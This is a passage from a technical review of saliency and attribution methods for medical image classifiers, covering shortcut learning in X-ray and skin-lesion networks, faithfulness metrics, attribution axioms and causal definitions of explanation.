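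They also checked whether each metric ranked the methods in the same order from one image to the next. On their measure, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector, which was easy to rank consistently. A method's average score is therefore a poor guide to whether its map for a particular patient is faithful.

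Tomsett and colleagues stress that these results come from a single network and show only that the metrics can be unreliable. Jin and colleagues' results suggest that the problem extends to medical scans. Across the 16 methods, the glioma deletion scores were essentially uncorrelated with the artificial tumour scores (−0.05).

### What a low deletion score measures

Chockler and colleagues argue that a low deletion score reflects the network and the image more than the explanation. In one photograph of a starfish, any of four separate areas was enough for the network to recognise it. Their map had an excellent insertion score of 0.97 but a mediocre deletion score of 0.32, because the network kept recognising the starfish until most of those areas had been removed. For a photograph of a bison with only one such area, the deletion score was 0.1.

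The toy network with four regions shows why. It outputs 1 if A and B are both visible or if C is, so removing a single region never brings the output to 0. The best possible deletion order starts with C and then A, which gives the outputs 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and a deletion area of 0.375. If the network needed only C, a perfect map would score 0.125. Both maps have an insertion area of 0.875, and the difference in their deletion areas comes entirely from the network.

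This is a good reason not to compare deletion scores across patients or networks. It is a weaker objection to comparing two maps of the same image and network, since the toy network's area rises to 0.625 if a map ranks A and B ahead of C. Chockler and colleagues also have an interest in the question, because their method, ReX, had the best insertion score on a standard set of photographs with a ResNet50 but ranked sixth of nine on deletion.

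However, the other methods' scores in that comparison support their doubts. Grad-CAM came second on insertion and last on deletion. GradientSHAP, whose maps are diffuse and cover large areas, came first on deletion with 0.098. Its insertion score was only 0.65, against 1.01 for Grad-CAM (the scores are normalised and can exceed 1). Deleting scattered pixels probably makes a photograph unlike the images the network was trained on very quickly, which would favour speckled maps. ROAR, where the new network adapts to the gaps during training, has the opposite bias and favours smooth maps.

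## Can heat maps reveal that a network relies on the wrong thing?

A network that relies on a shortcut can pass every accuracy test at the hospital that supplied its training images and then fail at another hospital. Accuracy tests can't reveal the problem if the test images contain the same shortcut, but a faithful heat map might. This use of heat maps matters most for safety.

### How researchers found the known shortcuts

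Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained CNNs on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. A trivial model that ignored the images and ranked patients by hospital reached an AUROC of 0.861. The CNN trained on both collections scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

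To test whether an X-ray reveals which hospital it came from, Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Its heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but the token stood out only after they subtracted the average from each map. On average, 35.7 of the 49 regions in the map's grid were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty, so a developer who saw the map and covered the token would have left most of the shortcut in place.

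These maps also explained the network that identified hospitals, not the one that diagnosed pneumonia. Zech and colleagues tested the diagnosis without maps, by training on 10,000 patients each from Mount Sinai and the NIH and varying how common pneumonia was at each. When the rate was 5% at both, the network scored 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the network scored 0.899 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.641 on those from Indiana.

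Researchers found a scanner difference within Mount Sinai by looking through the images themselves. The wards and the emergency department used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were archived with black and white inverted. A CNN told the two departments' images apart without error.

Heat maps helped more with COVID-19 classifiers. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks the way several published classifiers had been trained, with positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. The networks lost half their performance on X-rays from other hospitals, which was already good reason to suspect a shortcut. The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right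 markers, arrows, the corners of the image and the diaphragm.

DeGrave and colleagues then confirmed what the maps suggested by editing the X-rays. When they swapped the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, the network's odds of COVID-19 for the positive one fell by a factor of about 280. None of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size lowered the odds as much. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image multiplied the odds by about 700.

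The evidence that networks rely on chest drains and skin markings came from methods other than heat maps. According to DeGrave's *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), researchers discovered the reliance on drains by analysing subgroups of patients, checking whether a network still detects a pneumothorax when the image shows no drain. Zech and colleagues warn that a network with this fault could miss untreated patients in an emergency department. To study skin markings, researchers tested a skin cancer classifier approved for use in Europe. They compared its outputs for the same moles before and after someone drew on the patient's skin with surgical ink, so a change in output pointed to the ink.

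Saliency maps can't reveal that a network relies on the wrong thing if hardly anyone looks at them. DeGrave notes that groups developing COVID-19 classifiers reported only one to three maps each.

### Planting a shortcut on purpose

In real cases, nobody knows in advance what the network relies on, so it's hard to say how often a heat map would miss it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues avoided this problem by planting the shortcut themselves. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the hand X-rays of one age group, then trained networks to estimate age. They also planted artefacts in knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. A network counted as reliant on an artefact if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of them to the class that had carried it in training,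 and as clean if at most 10% switched.

They scored the maps by structural similarity (SSIM), so the results are degrees of resemblance, not rates of detection. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the scores for the hand X-rays:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
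| Reliant network's map of a tagged image, against the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean network's map of a tagged image, against the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Reliant and clean networks' maps of an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Reliant network's map of a blurred image, against the blurred area | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The maps resembled the tag both for networks that relied on it and for networks that ignored it, and the difference was not large. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient's maps resembled the tag less for the reliant network (0.71) than for the clean one (0.76). Some of this may be because SSIM gives high scores to mostly black pictures. Either way, a red patch on the tag is weak evidence that the network uses the tag. The blur barely showed up in the maps.

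The comparison on untagged images represents a developer who doesn't know that the tag matters and looks only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would give no warning. This is clearly right for guided backpropagation, because the reliant and clean networks had very similar maps. For the other three methods, the similarity was below 0.4, which is weak on the paper's own scale, so the maps did differ. But a developer has no clean network to compare with, and Arun and colleagues found that retraining a network can by itself change its maps a lot.

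Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how strongly they would recommend a dog breed classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. Without any explanation, the median rating for a reliant network was 4. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, whether or not the participants had been warned about spurious signals, although the effect was statistically significant only for those without a warning. The maps made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the network. Only one group went as low as 2. Its members had received the warning and saw the results of TCAV, a method that measures how much a class depends on a concept the user supplies, such as "hospital tag". Someone has to think of the tag before TCAV can test for it. (The study doesn't settle whether clinicians would notice a biased model, since they know far more about scans than most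 people know about dog breeds.)

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion, arguing that explanations often contain information about an unknown shortcut, but in a form that people can't see. If so, a program that compares many maps might detect a shortcut that a person looking at them would miss.

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, report better results for some methods. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted obstruction to between 0% and 100% of the CheXpert X-rays that showed an enlarged heart. The test images contained the artefact at the same rate as the training images, so the networks' AUROC rose as the artefact became more common, to almost 1 when every positive image had it. The main score was the share of the artefact's pixels in the top 10% of the map, so a random map would score about 0.1.

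SHAP did extremely well on the tag but poorly on the bright lines. Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the network relied on the artefact, which is consistent with the false alarms in the earlier experiment. Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP for checking an ordinary CNN. However, they knew where each artefact was, counted only images in which it flipped the prediction, and did not penalise maps for highlighting other places too. Their results show that SHAP can put a known shortcut among the hottest pixels. They leave it to future studies with people to find out whether someone who suspected nothing would notice it.

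The best overall performer was Attri-Net, a classifier that first makes a map for each disease and then bases its prediction on those maps. In a follow-up, *Attri-Net* (2024), the classifier's summary picture for an enlarged heart legibly showed the planted text "CXR-ROOM1", so a viewer could notice the tag without already suspecting one. But Attri-Net is not a post hoc method, so its success doesn't extend to maps of ordinary CNNs.

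### Do better maps mean better networks?

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) found that stopping a network from relying on a shortcut did not reliably improve its heat maps. They had expected an improvement, which should occur if heat maps reliably expose shortcuts.

One study used pneumonia X-rays taken either front to back or back to front. In the training set, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one direction, and in the test set the pattern was reversed. A standard network scored an AUROC of 0.20, far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, so it had clearly learned to rely on the direction. The study then tested several ways of training the network to ignore everything outside the boxes drawn by radiologists.

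One of these, ActDiff, penalises the network if its internal response changes when the pixels outside the box are shuffled. It raised the AUROC to 0.68, but the overlap (IoU) between the integrated gradients maps and the boxes fell from 0.05 to 0.02. Another, GradMask, penalises gradients outside the box. It raised the overlap of the gradient maps from 0.10 to 0.17, but the network's AUROC was 0.49, so a developer who chose the network with the best-looking maps would have chosen one that performed no better than chance.

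In a similar experiment on enlarged hearts, using images from two hospitals, ActDiff and GradMask improved both the maps and the AUROC. But training on images with shuffled surroundings gave the highest average AUROC (0.77, against 0.70 for the standard network) while barely improving the maps. Good maps and good generalisation occurred together consistently only on artificial images of crosses, where the shortcut was a small box in a corner.

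Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were small and the shifts extreme. The overlap scores for pneumonia were also so low throughout that they could hardly correlate with anything. Averaged over 500 images, the maps did show more heat on the shoulders and abdomen when the direction of the X-ray was a shortcut, but seeing this required hundreds of maps and a second network, trained without the shortcut, for comparison.

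### Shortcuts that have no location

A heat map gives each location a number, so it is badly suited to a shortcut that is everywhere. Suppose one hospital has sicker patients and brighter X-rays, and a network has learned to use nothing but the average brightness of the $n$ pixels:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i$$

The gradient is $1/n$ at every pixel, so the gradient map is a single colour. Integrated gradients with a black baseline give pixel $i$ the value $x_i/n$, which makes the heat map a copy of the X-ray. Both maps are correct by their own definitions. But the heart looks white on an X-ray, so it would be among the hottest areas in the second map, and a radiologist checking for an enlarged heart would probably be reassured.

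Shortcuts of this kind exist in real collections. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one possible shortcut, such as a difference in sharpness. If one of these networks can separate a collection's COVID-19 X-rays from the others, any classifier could learn the same shortcut. The networks found differences in both sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection, but found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. Because this method examines the data, it can reveal shortcuts before developers train a classifier. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* takes a similar approach, with software that summarises a collection and suggests which images to check by hand.

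A shortcut can also lie in the same part of the image as the disease. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, researchers kept only the lungs from COVID-19 X-rays, and the networks still learned to use differences between the data sources. Any heat map of such a network would highlight the lungs, where a radiologist would want it to.

### Changing the image instead of colouring it

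A counterfactual image shows how a picture would have to differ for the network to change its answer. Because it is a whole picture, it can show a change in colour or texture that a heat map can't. Researchers can make simple counterfactuals by editing an image directly, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers, but they have to know what to edit. A generative model can produce the changes without researchers specifying them.

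DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used this approach to audit five classifiers that separate melanoma from harmless lookalikes, including two smartphone apps. For each classifier, they trained generative models to turn a photograph into two realistic versions, one that the classifier called benign and one it called malignant. The training penalised changes that had no effect on the classifier's output. Two dermatologists then looked through thousands of these pairs without knowing which version was which, and described the differences in their own words.

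Many of the differences they found were medically sensible. For every classifier, the most common difference was how dark the mole was, and some classifiers also responded to irregular pigment patterns or the number of colours. But hair, brown spots, grooves and a pink tint on the surrounding skin also affected the predictions, sometimes in opposite directions for different classifiers. The classifiers rated photographs as more malignant when the surrounding skin was darker, and this effect was most noticeable in one whose training images showed only light skin.

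DeGrave and colleagues tested the effect of the pink tint by shifting the colour of 20,260 images. Pinker images received more benign predictions from one classifier, DeepDerm, and more malignant ones from one of the apps, Scanoma, which matched the counterfactuals. A change of lighting or camera could therefore alter a diagnosis. They believe that saliency maps would have missed most of the attributes they found. This is plausible because many of those attributes spread across the image or overlap the mole, but they did not run a direct comparison.

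The audit has limitations too. The generator may change several things at once, and DeGrave and colleagues could not tell whether the darker skin in their counterfactuals represented skin tone, lighting or both. The colour test is the only direct check, because most of the other attributes are too hard to edit separately. Dermatologists can report only differences they can see and name, so the audit would miss a pattern that means nothing to a human.

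Some newer work tries to find the shortcut inside the network. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) looks for the attention heads that cause a bias towards annotations on chest X-rays. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that relate image patches to one another. According to the paper, earlier studies established that medical networks use shortcuts, but not how the networks compute them.

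## Can a list of axioms define a correct attribution?

Grad-CAM, LIME and guided backpropagation are each a sequence of steps. Software that carries out the steps of Grad-CAM correctly produces a correct Grad-CAM map, whatever the map looks like. To call the map wrong, a critic needs a standard that doesn't come from the algorithm. When Draelos and Carin criticised Grad-CAM, their standard was which cells of the last feature map produced the score. Most methods come without such a standard.

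Sundararajan and colleagues tried to write such a list when they introduced integrated gradients. No experimental test they could think of could distinguish between the effects of altering the image, faults in the network and faults in the attribution method. They therefore chose as axioms the properties that any attribution ought to have, and looked for a method that satisfied them all.

### The axioms

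Sensitivity requires that if an image and its baseline differ in only one feature and the network's outputs for them differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. A companion axiom requires an attribution of 0 for any feature that never affects the output. The plain gradient violates sensitivity because of saturation, and guided backpropagation violates it too.

Implementation invariance requires the same attributions for any two networks that give the same output for every input, however different their weights. Consider these two:

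$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

Both networks output 0 when $x_1$ is below 1, and their formulas are the same otherwise. At $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, both output 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give the inputs 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks. DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for $f$ but 2 and −1 for $g$, because it divides the output layer by layer and the constant 1 is in a different layer in each network. A network that computes $f - g$ always outputs 0, yet DeepLIFT gives its inputs −0.5 and 0.5. LRP also breaks this axiom. Sundararajan and colleagues object that training may settle on either set of weights by chance, which should not affect the explanation.

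Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the output for the image minus the output for the baseline. In the four-region example, that difference is 1. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give 1/6 + 1/6 + 2/3 + 0 = 1, while the occlusion scores add up to 0, the LIME scores to 5/4 and the RISE scores to 25/8.

Linearity requires that when a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, $a f_1 + b f_2$, its attributions are the same weighted sum of those networks' attributions.

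| Method | Completeness | Sensitivity | 0 for unused features | Implementation invariance | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, with its sign | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guided backpropagation | No | No | No | No | No |
| DeepLIFT | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Occlusion, one region at a time | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exact Shapley values | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

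Most of these entries agree with Sarpong and Commey's comparison. However, Sarpong and Commey state that DeepLIFT gives unused features an attribution of 0 and that it is implementation invariant under its "Rescale" rule. The example above uses that rule and contradicts both claims.

Sensitivity is a weak requirement because it applies only when two images differ in a single feature. An X-ray and a black image differ in thousands of pixels, so the axiom doesn't constrain a map that compares them. Occlusion satisfies sensitivity even though it gives all four regions of the toy network a score of 0. Completeness rules out those scores.

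### What Shapley's axioms settle

Shapley's 1953 axioms are closely related. The payoffs must add up to the total (efficiency), interchangeable players must receive the same amount (symmetry), a player who never makes a difference must receive nothing (dummy), and a player's payoff in a combination of games must be the same combination of that player's payoffs in the separate games (linearity). Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies all four.

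The toy network shows why. Its output is $F = ab + c - abc$, and the axioms leave no choice about any of the three terms. The term $ab$ is 1 only if A and B are both visible. C and D never affect it, so they get 0, and A and B are interchangeable, so they get 1/2 each. By the same reasoning, C gets all of $c$, and A, B and C each get 1/3 of $abc$. Linearity then combines the terms:

$$\phi_A = \tfrac12 + 0 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac16, \qquad \phi_C = 0 + 1 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac23$$

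Any function of visible and hidden regions can be written as a sum of such terms, so the argument works for every network.

But it assumes that the network has an output for each set of visible regions, which depends on what replaces the hidden ones. Sarpong and Commey describe three common choices: fill the gap with a fixed baseline, average the output over fillings from other images, or average it only over fillings that fit the visible part. The two averages agree in general only if the features are statistically independent, and neighbouring patches of lung are not. Sarpong and Commey also cite a catalogue of at least four "Shapley values" for explaining models, which differ even on simple examples.

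Changing only the baseline can completely change the attributions while still satisfying every axiom, as in Sarpong and Commey's example of a model that multiplies two inputs, $x_1x_2$, with both equal to 1. Suppose the inputs are two signs of disease and the network outputs 1 only if both are present. Each sign gets 1/2 if the baseline is an image with neither sign, but the first gets 0 and the second gets 1 if the baseline has only the first sign.

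Even with a fixed baseline, the axioms do not determine a single attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight path used by integrated gradients is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features equally. But Shapley values, which average over many paths, satisfy the same axioms and can give different attributions, as they did for the network that outputs the smaller of two inputs.

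The axioms also don't determine what a reader may conclude from the attribution values. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease. In one retinal photograph, the edges of the lesions had positive values and the interiors had negative ones. They concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of the lesion, which may be true but doesn't follow from any of the axioms.

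### An impossibility theorem

People often read a map as a prediction of how the model's output would change if part of the image changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that maps from complete and linear methods cannot, in general, be read this way. The theorem covers integrated gradients and SHAP, and one of the paper's examples is a watermark on an X-ray.

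Suppose a user wants to know how the output behaves while one pixel stays within a small distance $\delta$ of its current value. The output might be flat, in which case the network ignores small changes to the pixel, or it might rise with the pixel's brightness. The user sees only the attributions and may apply any rule to them. Let $p_0$ be the probability that the rule correctly answers "flat", for whichever flat network it handles worst, and let $p_1$ be the same for "rises". The theorem states that

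$$p_0 + p_1 \le 1$$

A user who ignores the map and tosses a coin gets 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so no rule has a better guarantee than guessing.

The proof needs two assumptions. First, the pixel can take a range of values around its current one, and the baseline includes a value more than $\delta$ away from the current one. A black baseline does, unless the pixel is almost black. Second, the networks under consideration include functions that behave in the chosen way near the image and follow straight lines elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

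A small example shows the main idea of the proof. Suppose a watermark pixel has brightness 0.8, the baseline is 0, and the output depends on no other pixel. Completeness and linearity then imply that the pixel's attribution is $F(0.8) - F(0)$. Network P always outputs 0.5. Network Q's output is 0.5 at brightness 0, falls linearly to 0.1 at brightness 0.7, and then rises linearly to 0.9 at brightness 0.9, passing through 0.5 at 0.8. The attribution is 0 for both networks, even though the watermark has no effect on P's output and a change of 0.1 in its brightness moves Q's output to 0.1 or 0.9.

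The same construction works for any two behaviours near the image. Neither behaviour restricts the output at the baseline, so we can always change the function farther from the image to give the attribution any chosen value. Two networks with different behaviour near the image can therefore have the same attribution, and the user's rule must give each answer with the same probability for both. If the rule gives the answer "rises" with probability $q$, then $p_1$ is at most $q$ and $p_0$ is at most $1 - q$.

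Researchers do make this mistake. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. In network Q, the attribution is exactly zero even though the pixel matters a great deal.

### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem is about the worst case, and a network trained on real scans may never behave like Q. It also concerns small changes. For both P and Q, an attribution of 0 correctly indicates that turning the pixel black would leave the output unchanged. That might be enough for a developer who only wants to know what happens if the watermark disappears. But the attribution is reliable even for this purpose only if features don't interact. In the toy network, C has a Shapley value of 2/3, yet hiding C doesn't change the output.

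Bilodeau and colleagues also looked beyond the worst case. They took the simple functions $ax^n - x$, drew $a$ from a bell curve, and compared the sign of the attribution at $x = 1$ with the sign of the slope there. The signs differed in 25% to 50% of cases. (The proof assumes, without saying so, that the baseline's average is 0.)

Their experiments used CNNs trained on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small photographs. For each collection, they trained ten networks and took 20 images and a sample of ten pixels. They varied each pixel by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted whether brightening it would raise the output, or whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance. So did the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, so completeness and linearity cannot be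 the only problem. Single pixels are a harsh test, because a radiologist reads a map by region. On tabular data, such as credit applications, the simpler methods sometimes did much better than chance.

Several things escape the theorem. If the network is linear, all the methods recover its behaviour exactly. The plain gradient, which fails both completeness and sensitivity, is reliable for sufficiently small changes. Integrated gradients are not, since they still depend on what the network does near the baseline. (Integrated gradients are also complete only if the network is differentiable at almost every point on the path. The 2017 paper claimed more, and Bilodeau and colleagues cite a refutation.)

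Researchers can also skip attribution and query the network directly. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a watermark of ten pixels and a network whose output changes no faster than its input. About 20,000 runs are enough to test whether changing the pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%, detecting over 90% of responsive networks with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this test is impractical for a large watermark. But a narrower question, such as whether erasing the whole watermark changes the diagnosis, can take only two runs, one with the watermark and one without, although the result depends on what replaces it.

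The theorem is about what a user can infer from attribution values. Sarpong and Commey take it to mean that disagreement between methods is unavoidable, but two methods could agree perfectly and both be uninformative. Sarpong and Commey also report an emerging consensus in biomedical work in favour of methods that satisfy completeness and sensitivity. The theorem is a good reason to doubt that preference, at least when the user wants to know how the network would respond to a change.

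### Building attributions from simple blocks

The axioms may be too strict as well as too loose. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show that any method that is complete and linear and gives unused features 0 equals the gradient multiplied by the change from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method also responds smoothly to changes in the network, the remainder is at most

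$$\frac{L\,d\,M}{2}$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $M$ measures how sharply the network's function curves, and $L$ is how strongly the attributions respond to changes in the function. They conclude that all such methods give similar results, close to the gradient times the input. This is convincing for nearly linear networks. But an X-ray has tens of thousands of pixels, so the bound may be far too large to mean anything. In the toy network, the gradient at the full image is 0 and the remainder is the entire answer.

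Their alternative keeps linearity and drops the other axioms. They start with functions so simple that the right explanation should be obvious. With two features scaled from 0 to 1, such a function is 1 if $x_1$ lies between $a$ and $b$ and $x_2$ lies between $c$ and $d$, and 0 otherwise. If $x_1$ is in its range, they give it $d - c$, the width of the other feature's range, because the output depends more on $x_1$ when the condition on $x_2$ is easy to meet. Sums of these blocks can approximate any continuous function. If similar functions must also get similar attributions, the blocks determine the rest:

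$$\phi_1 = \int_0^1 F(x_1, y)\,dy$$

This is the average output when the first feature keeps its value and the other one varies over its whole range.

On the toy network, the same rule gives A and B 3/4 each, C 1 and D 5/8, which are the RISE scores from the earlier table. The blank corner of the film gets more than half as much as the region that is enough for the diagnosis. The blocks already have this problem. If the range for $x_1$ runs from 0 to 1, the first feature makes no difference but still receives $d - c$. Taimeskhanov and Garreau allow other attributions for the blocks, and some of these recover existing methods. The user then has to choose a block rule instead of a baseline, and the framework has no criterion for which rule is correct.

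### Staying with real images

Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, argue that feature attribution never had a formal problem definition. Under their definition, each score measures how much a feature's value influenced the classifier's prediction, and the score is valid only if the data distribution supports it. They require an explanation to be built from an unmodified dataset, without artificial examples.

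LIME fails this requirement because it creates altered copies of the image. The usual versions of SHAP fail because they mix values from different images. A version that retrains the classifier on every subset of features would pass, but it would take too much computation to be practical. The requirement avoids the unnatural masked images that make deletion tests hard to interpret. But it only restricts how a score may be computed, so it can't be used to decide which of two permitted scores is correct.

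Their own method, DFAX, compares how common the feature's value is in two groups of images:

$$I_s = p_s(x_s \mid \text{predicted class}) - p_s(x_s \mid \text{other classes})$$

Here $p_s$ is the estimated density of feature $s$ in each group, and the classifier's predictions define the groups. If a pixel's brightness has a density of 3 among images the classifier labels pneumothorax and 0.5 among the rest, its score is 2.5. DFAX doesn't need to query the classifier again once it has the predictions.

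That is convenient, but it means DFAX can't show what the classifier used. Suppose a network detects pneumothorax only from the edge of the collapsed lung, and most of the patients it flags also have a chest drain in roughly the same place. DFAX would highlight the drain. Two networks that make the same predictions on the dataset also get identical maps, even if one relies on the lung and the other on the drain. Li and Ting point out that the method can use the true labels instead of the predictions, in which case it explains the data without involving a classifier. DFAX also assumes that a given pixel means the same thing in every image. That is roughly true of the centred digits and clothes they tested, but less true of X-rays of patients who stand differently in front of the detector.

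### Reporting the choices

Sarpong and Commey don't try to single out one correct attribution. They argue that every method depends on assumptions and propose a checklist of ten things that a study should report:

- the model and the exact output explained, such as a class score or a probability
- what counts as a feature, and how the software rescaled, clipped or coloured the map
- the baseline
- the meaning of "missing", or the way of masking
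- the path or sampling scheme
- the axioms that the method satisfies and those it doesn't
- the number of samples or steps, and the resulting error
- the result of a randomisation test
- a measure of faithfulness or stability
- the known failures that might apply

This is their proposal, not an agreed standard. It would let a reader see which choices led to two conflicting maps of the same X-ray, but the reader would still have to decide which choices suit the question about the patient.

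## Can an explanation be defined as a cause?

Axioms such as completeness restrict how a method divides credit among pixels, but they don't define what qualifies a pixel for credit. One possible criterion is that the pixel helps cause the network's output. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) takes a definition of explanation that Halpern developed for events of any kind and applies it to networks that classify images.

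### Halpern's definition

The definition uses a causal model $M$, which is a list of variables and an equation for each one that gives its value in terms of the others. A context $\vec u$ fixes whatever the model takes as given. The expression

$$(M,\vec u)\models[\vec X\leftarrow\vec x]\,\varphi$$

means that in this context, setting the variables $\vec X$ to the values $\vec x$ makes the statement $\varphi$ true.

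An obvious test for a cause, whether the outcome would have happened without it, can fail. In a well-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Suzy's throw clearly broke the bottle, even though the bottle would have broken without it. Halpern solves this by holding some facts at their actual values while changing the suspected cause. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, removing Suzy's throw leaves the bottle whole, so her throw counts as a cause.

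Formally, the facts $\vec X=\vec x$ count as an actual cause of $\varphi$ in the context $\vec u$ if:

- $\vec X=\vec x$ and $\varphi$ are both true in $(M,\vec u)$
- $\varphi$ becomes false when $\vec X$ takes some other values $\vec x'$ while certain variables $\vec W$ (possibly none) keep their actual values $\vec w$, or in symbols $(M,\vec u)\models[\vec W\leftarrow\vec w,\ \vec X\leftarrow\vec x']\,\neg\varphi$
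- no smaller part of $\vec X$ meets the second condition

An explanation must also guarantee the outcome, and it must do so in every context that the person asking considers possible. If $\mathcal K$ is the set of those contexts, $\vec X=\vec x$ explains $\varphi$ if:

- $(M,\vec u)\models[\vec X\leftarrow\vec x]\,\varphi$ for every $\vec u$ in $\mathcal K$
- in every context in $\mathcal K$ where $\vec X=\vec x$ and $\varphi$ are both true, at least one of the facts in $\vec X=\vec x$ is part of an actual cause of $\varphi$
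- no smaller part of $\vec X$ meets these two conditions
- $\vec X=\vec x$ and $\varphi$ are both true in at least one context in $\mathcal K$

Suzy's throw meets all four. Whenever she throws, the bottle shatters whatever Billy does, and her throw is a cause each time.

### From rocks to pixels

For one image and one network, the model has a variable for each pixel, which is 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if it is masked. The output $O$ is 1 if the network still gives the answer it gave for the whole image. No pixel affects another. Chockler and Halpern prove that in such a model, the condition about causes follows from the other conditions, as long as some masking changes the answer. An explanation is then any set of pixels that is sufficient for the answer and contains no redundant pixels.

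Chockler and colleagues also reduce the set of contexts to one, the fully masked image $\vec u_0$. A set of pixels $\vec V$ explains the answer if

$$(M,\vec u_0)\models[\vec V=1](O=1)$$

and no strict subset of it does the same. In other words, it is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the network's answer when all the others are masked, or a sufficient pixel set for short.

The toy network with four regions outputs 1 if A and B are both visible or if C is visible. Its sufficient sets are {A, B} and {C}. Adding D to either set would break the minimality condition.

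Chockler and colleagues prove that a set is sufficient in this sense exactly when its absence is an actual cause of the blank image not getting the answer. The causes of the real image's answer can be different. Hiding C in the real image changes nothing because A and B are still there, so C alone is not an actual cause of that answer under Halpern's definition. The actual causes are {A, C} and {B, C}.

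To get a heat map from these sets, Chockler and colleagues give each pixel a "sufficient responsibility" of 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient set that contains it. A and B get 1/2 each, C gets 1 and D gets 0. This ranks the regions in the same order as Shapley values do, but the gap between C and A is smaller.

The older definition of responsibility gives a different result. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) states it as $1/(1+|\Gamma|)$, where $\Gamma$ is the smallest set of other features that have to change before changing this one alters the answer. Hiding C alters the answer only if A or B is hidden too, so C gets 1/2, the same as A and B. The older score measures how close the answer is to depending on C, while the newer one measures how few other features are needed alongside C.

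Sufficiency in every context is a strict requirement, so Chockler and Halpern also allow partial explanations, which they grade with two probabilities. One, $\beta$, is the probability that setting $\vec X=\vec x$ produces the outcome. The other, $\alpha$, is the probability that $\vec X=\vec x$ includes part of a cause, given that $\vec X=\vec x$ and the outcome are both true. If all 16 maskings of the toy image are equally likely, region A has $\beta=3/4$, which is also its RISE score, and $\alpha=2/3$. Region D has a RISE score of 5/8 but can't be even a partial explanation, because showing it doesn't make the answer more likely.

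### Complete explanations

Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, add a requirement about the real image. If $\vec u_1$ is the image with nothing masked, hiding the set must change the answer:

$$(M,\vec u_1)\models[\vec V=0](O=0)$$

They call a set complete if it is both sufficient and necessary in this sense, and no strict subset of it is.

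| Requirement | Minimal sets in the toy network |
|---|---|
| Sufficient: the set alone keeps the answer | {A, B} and {C} |
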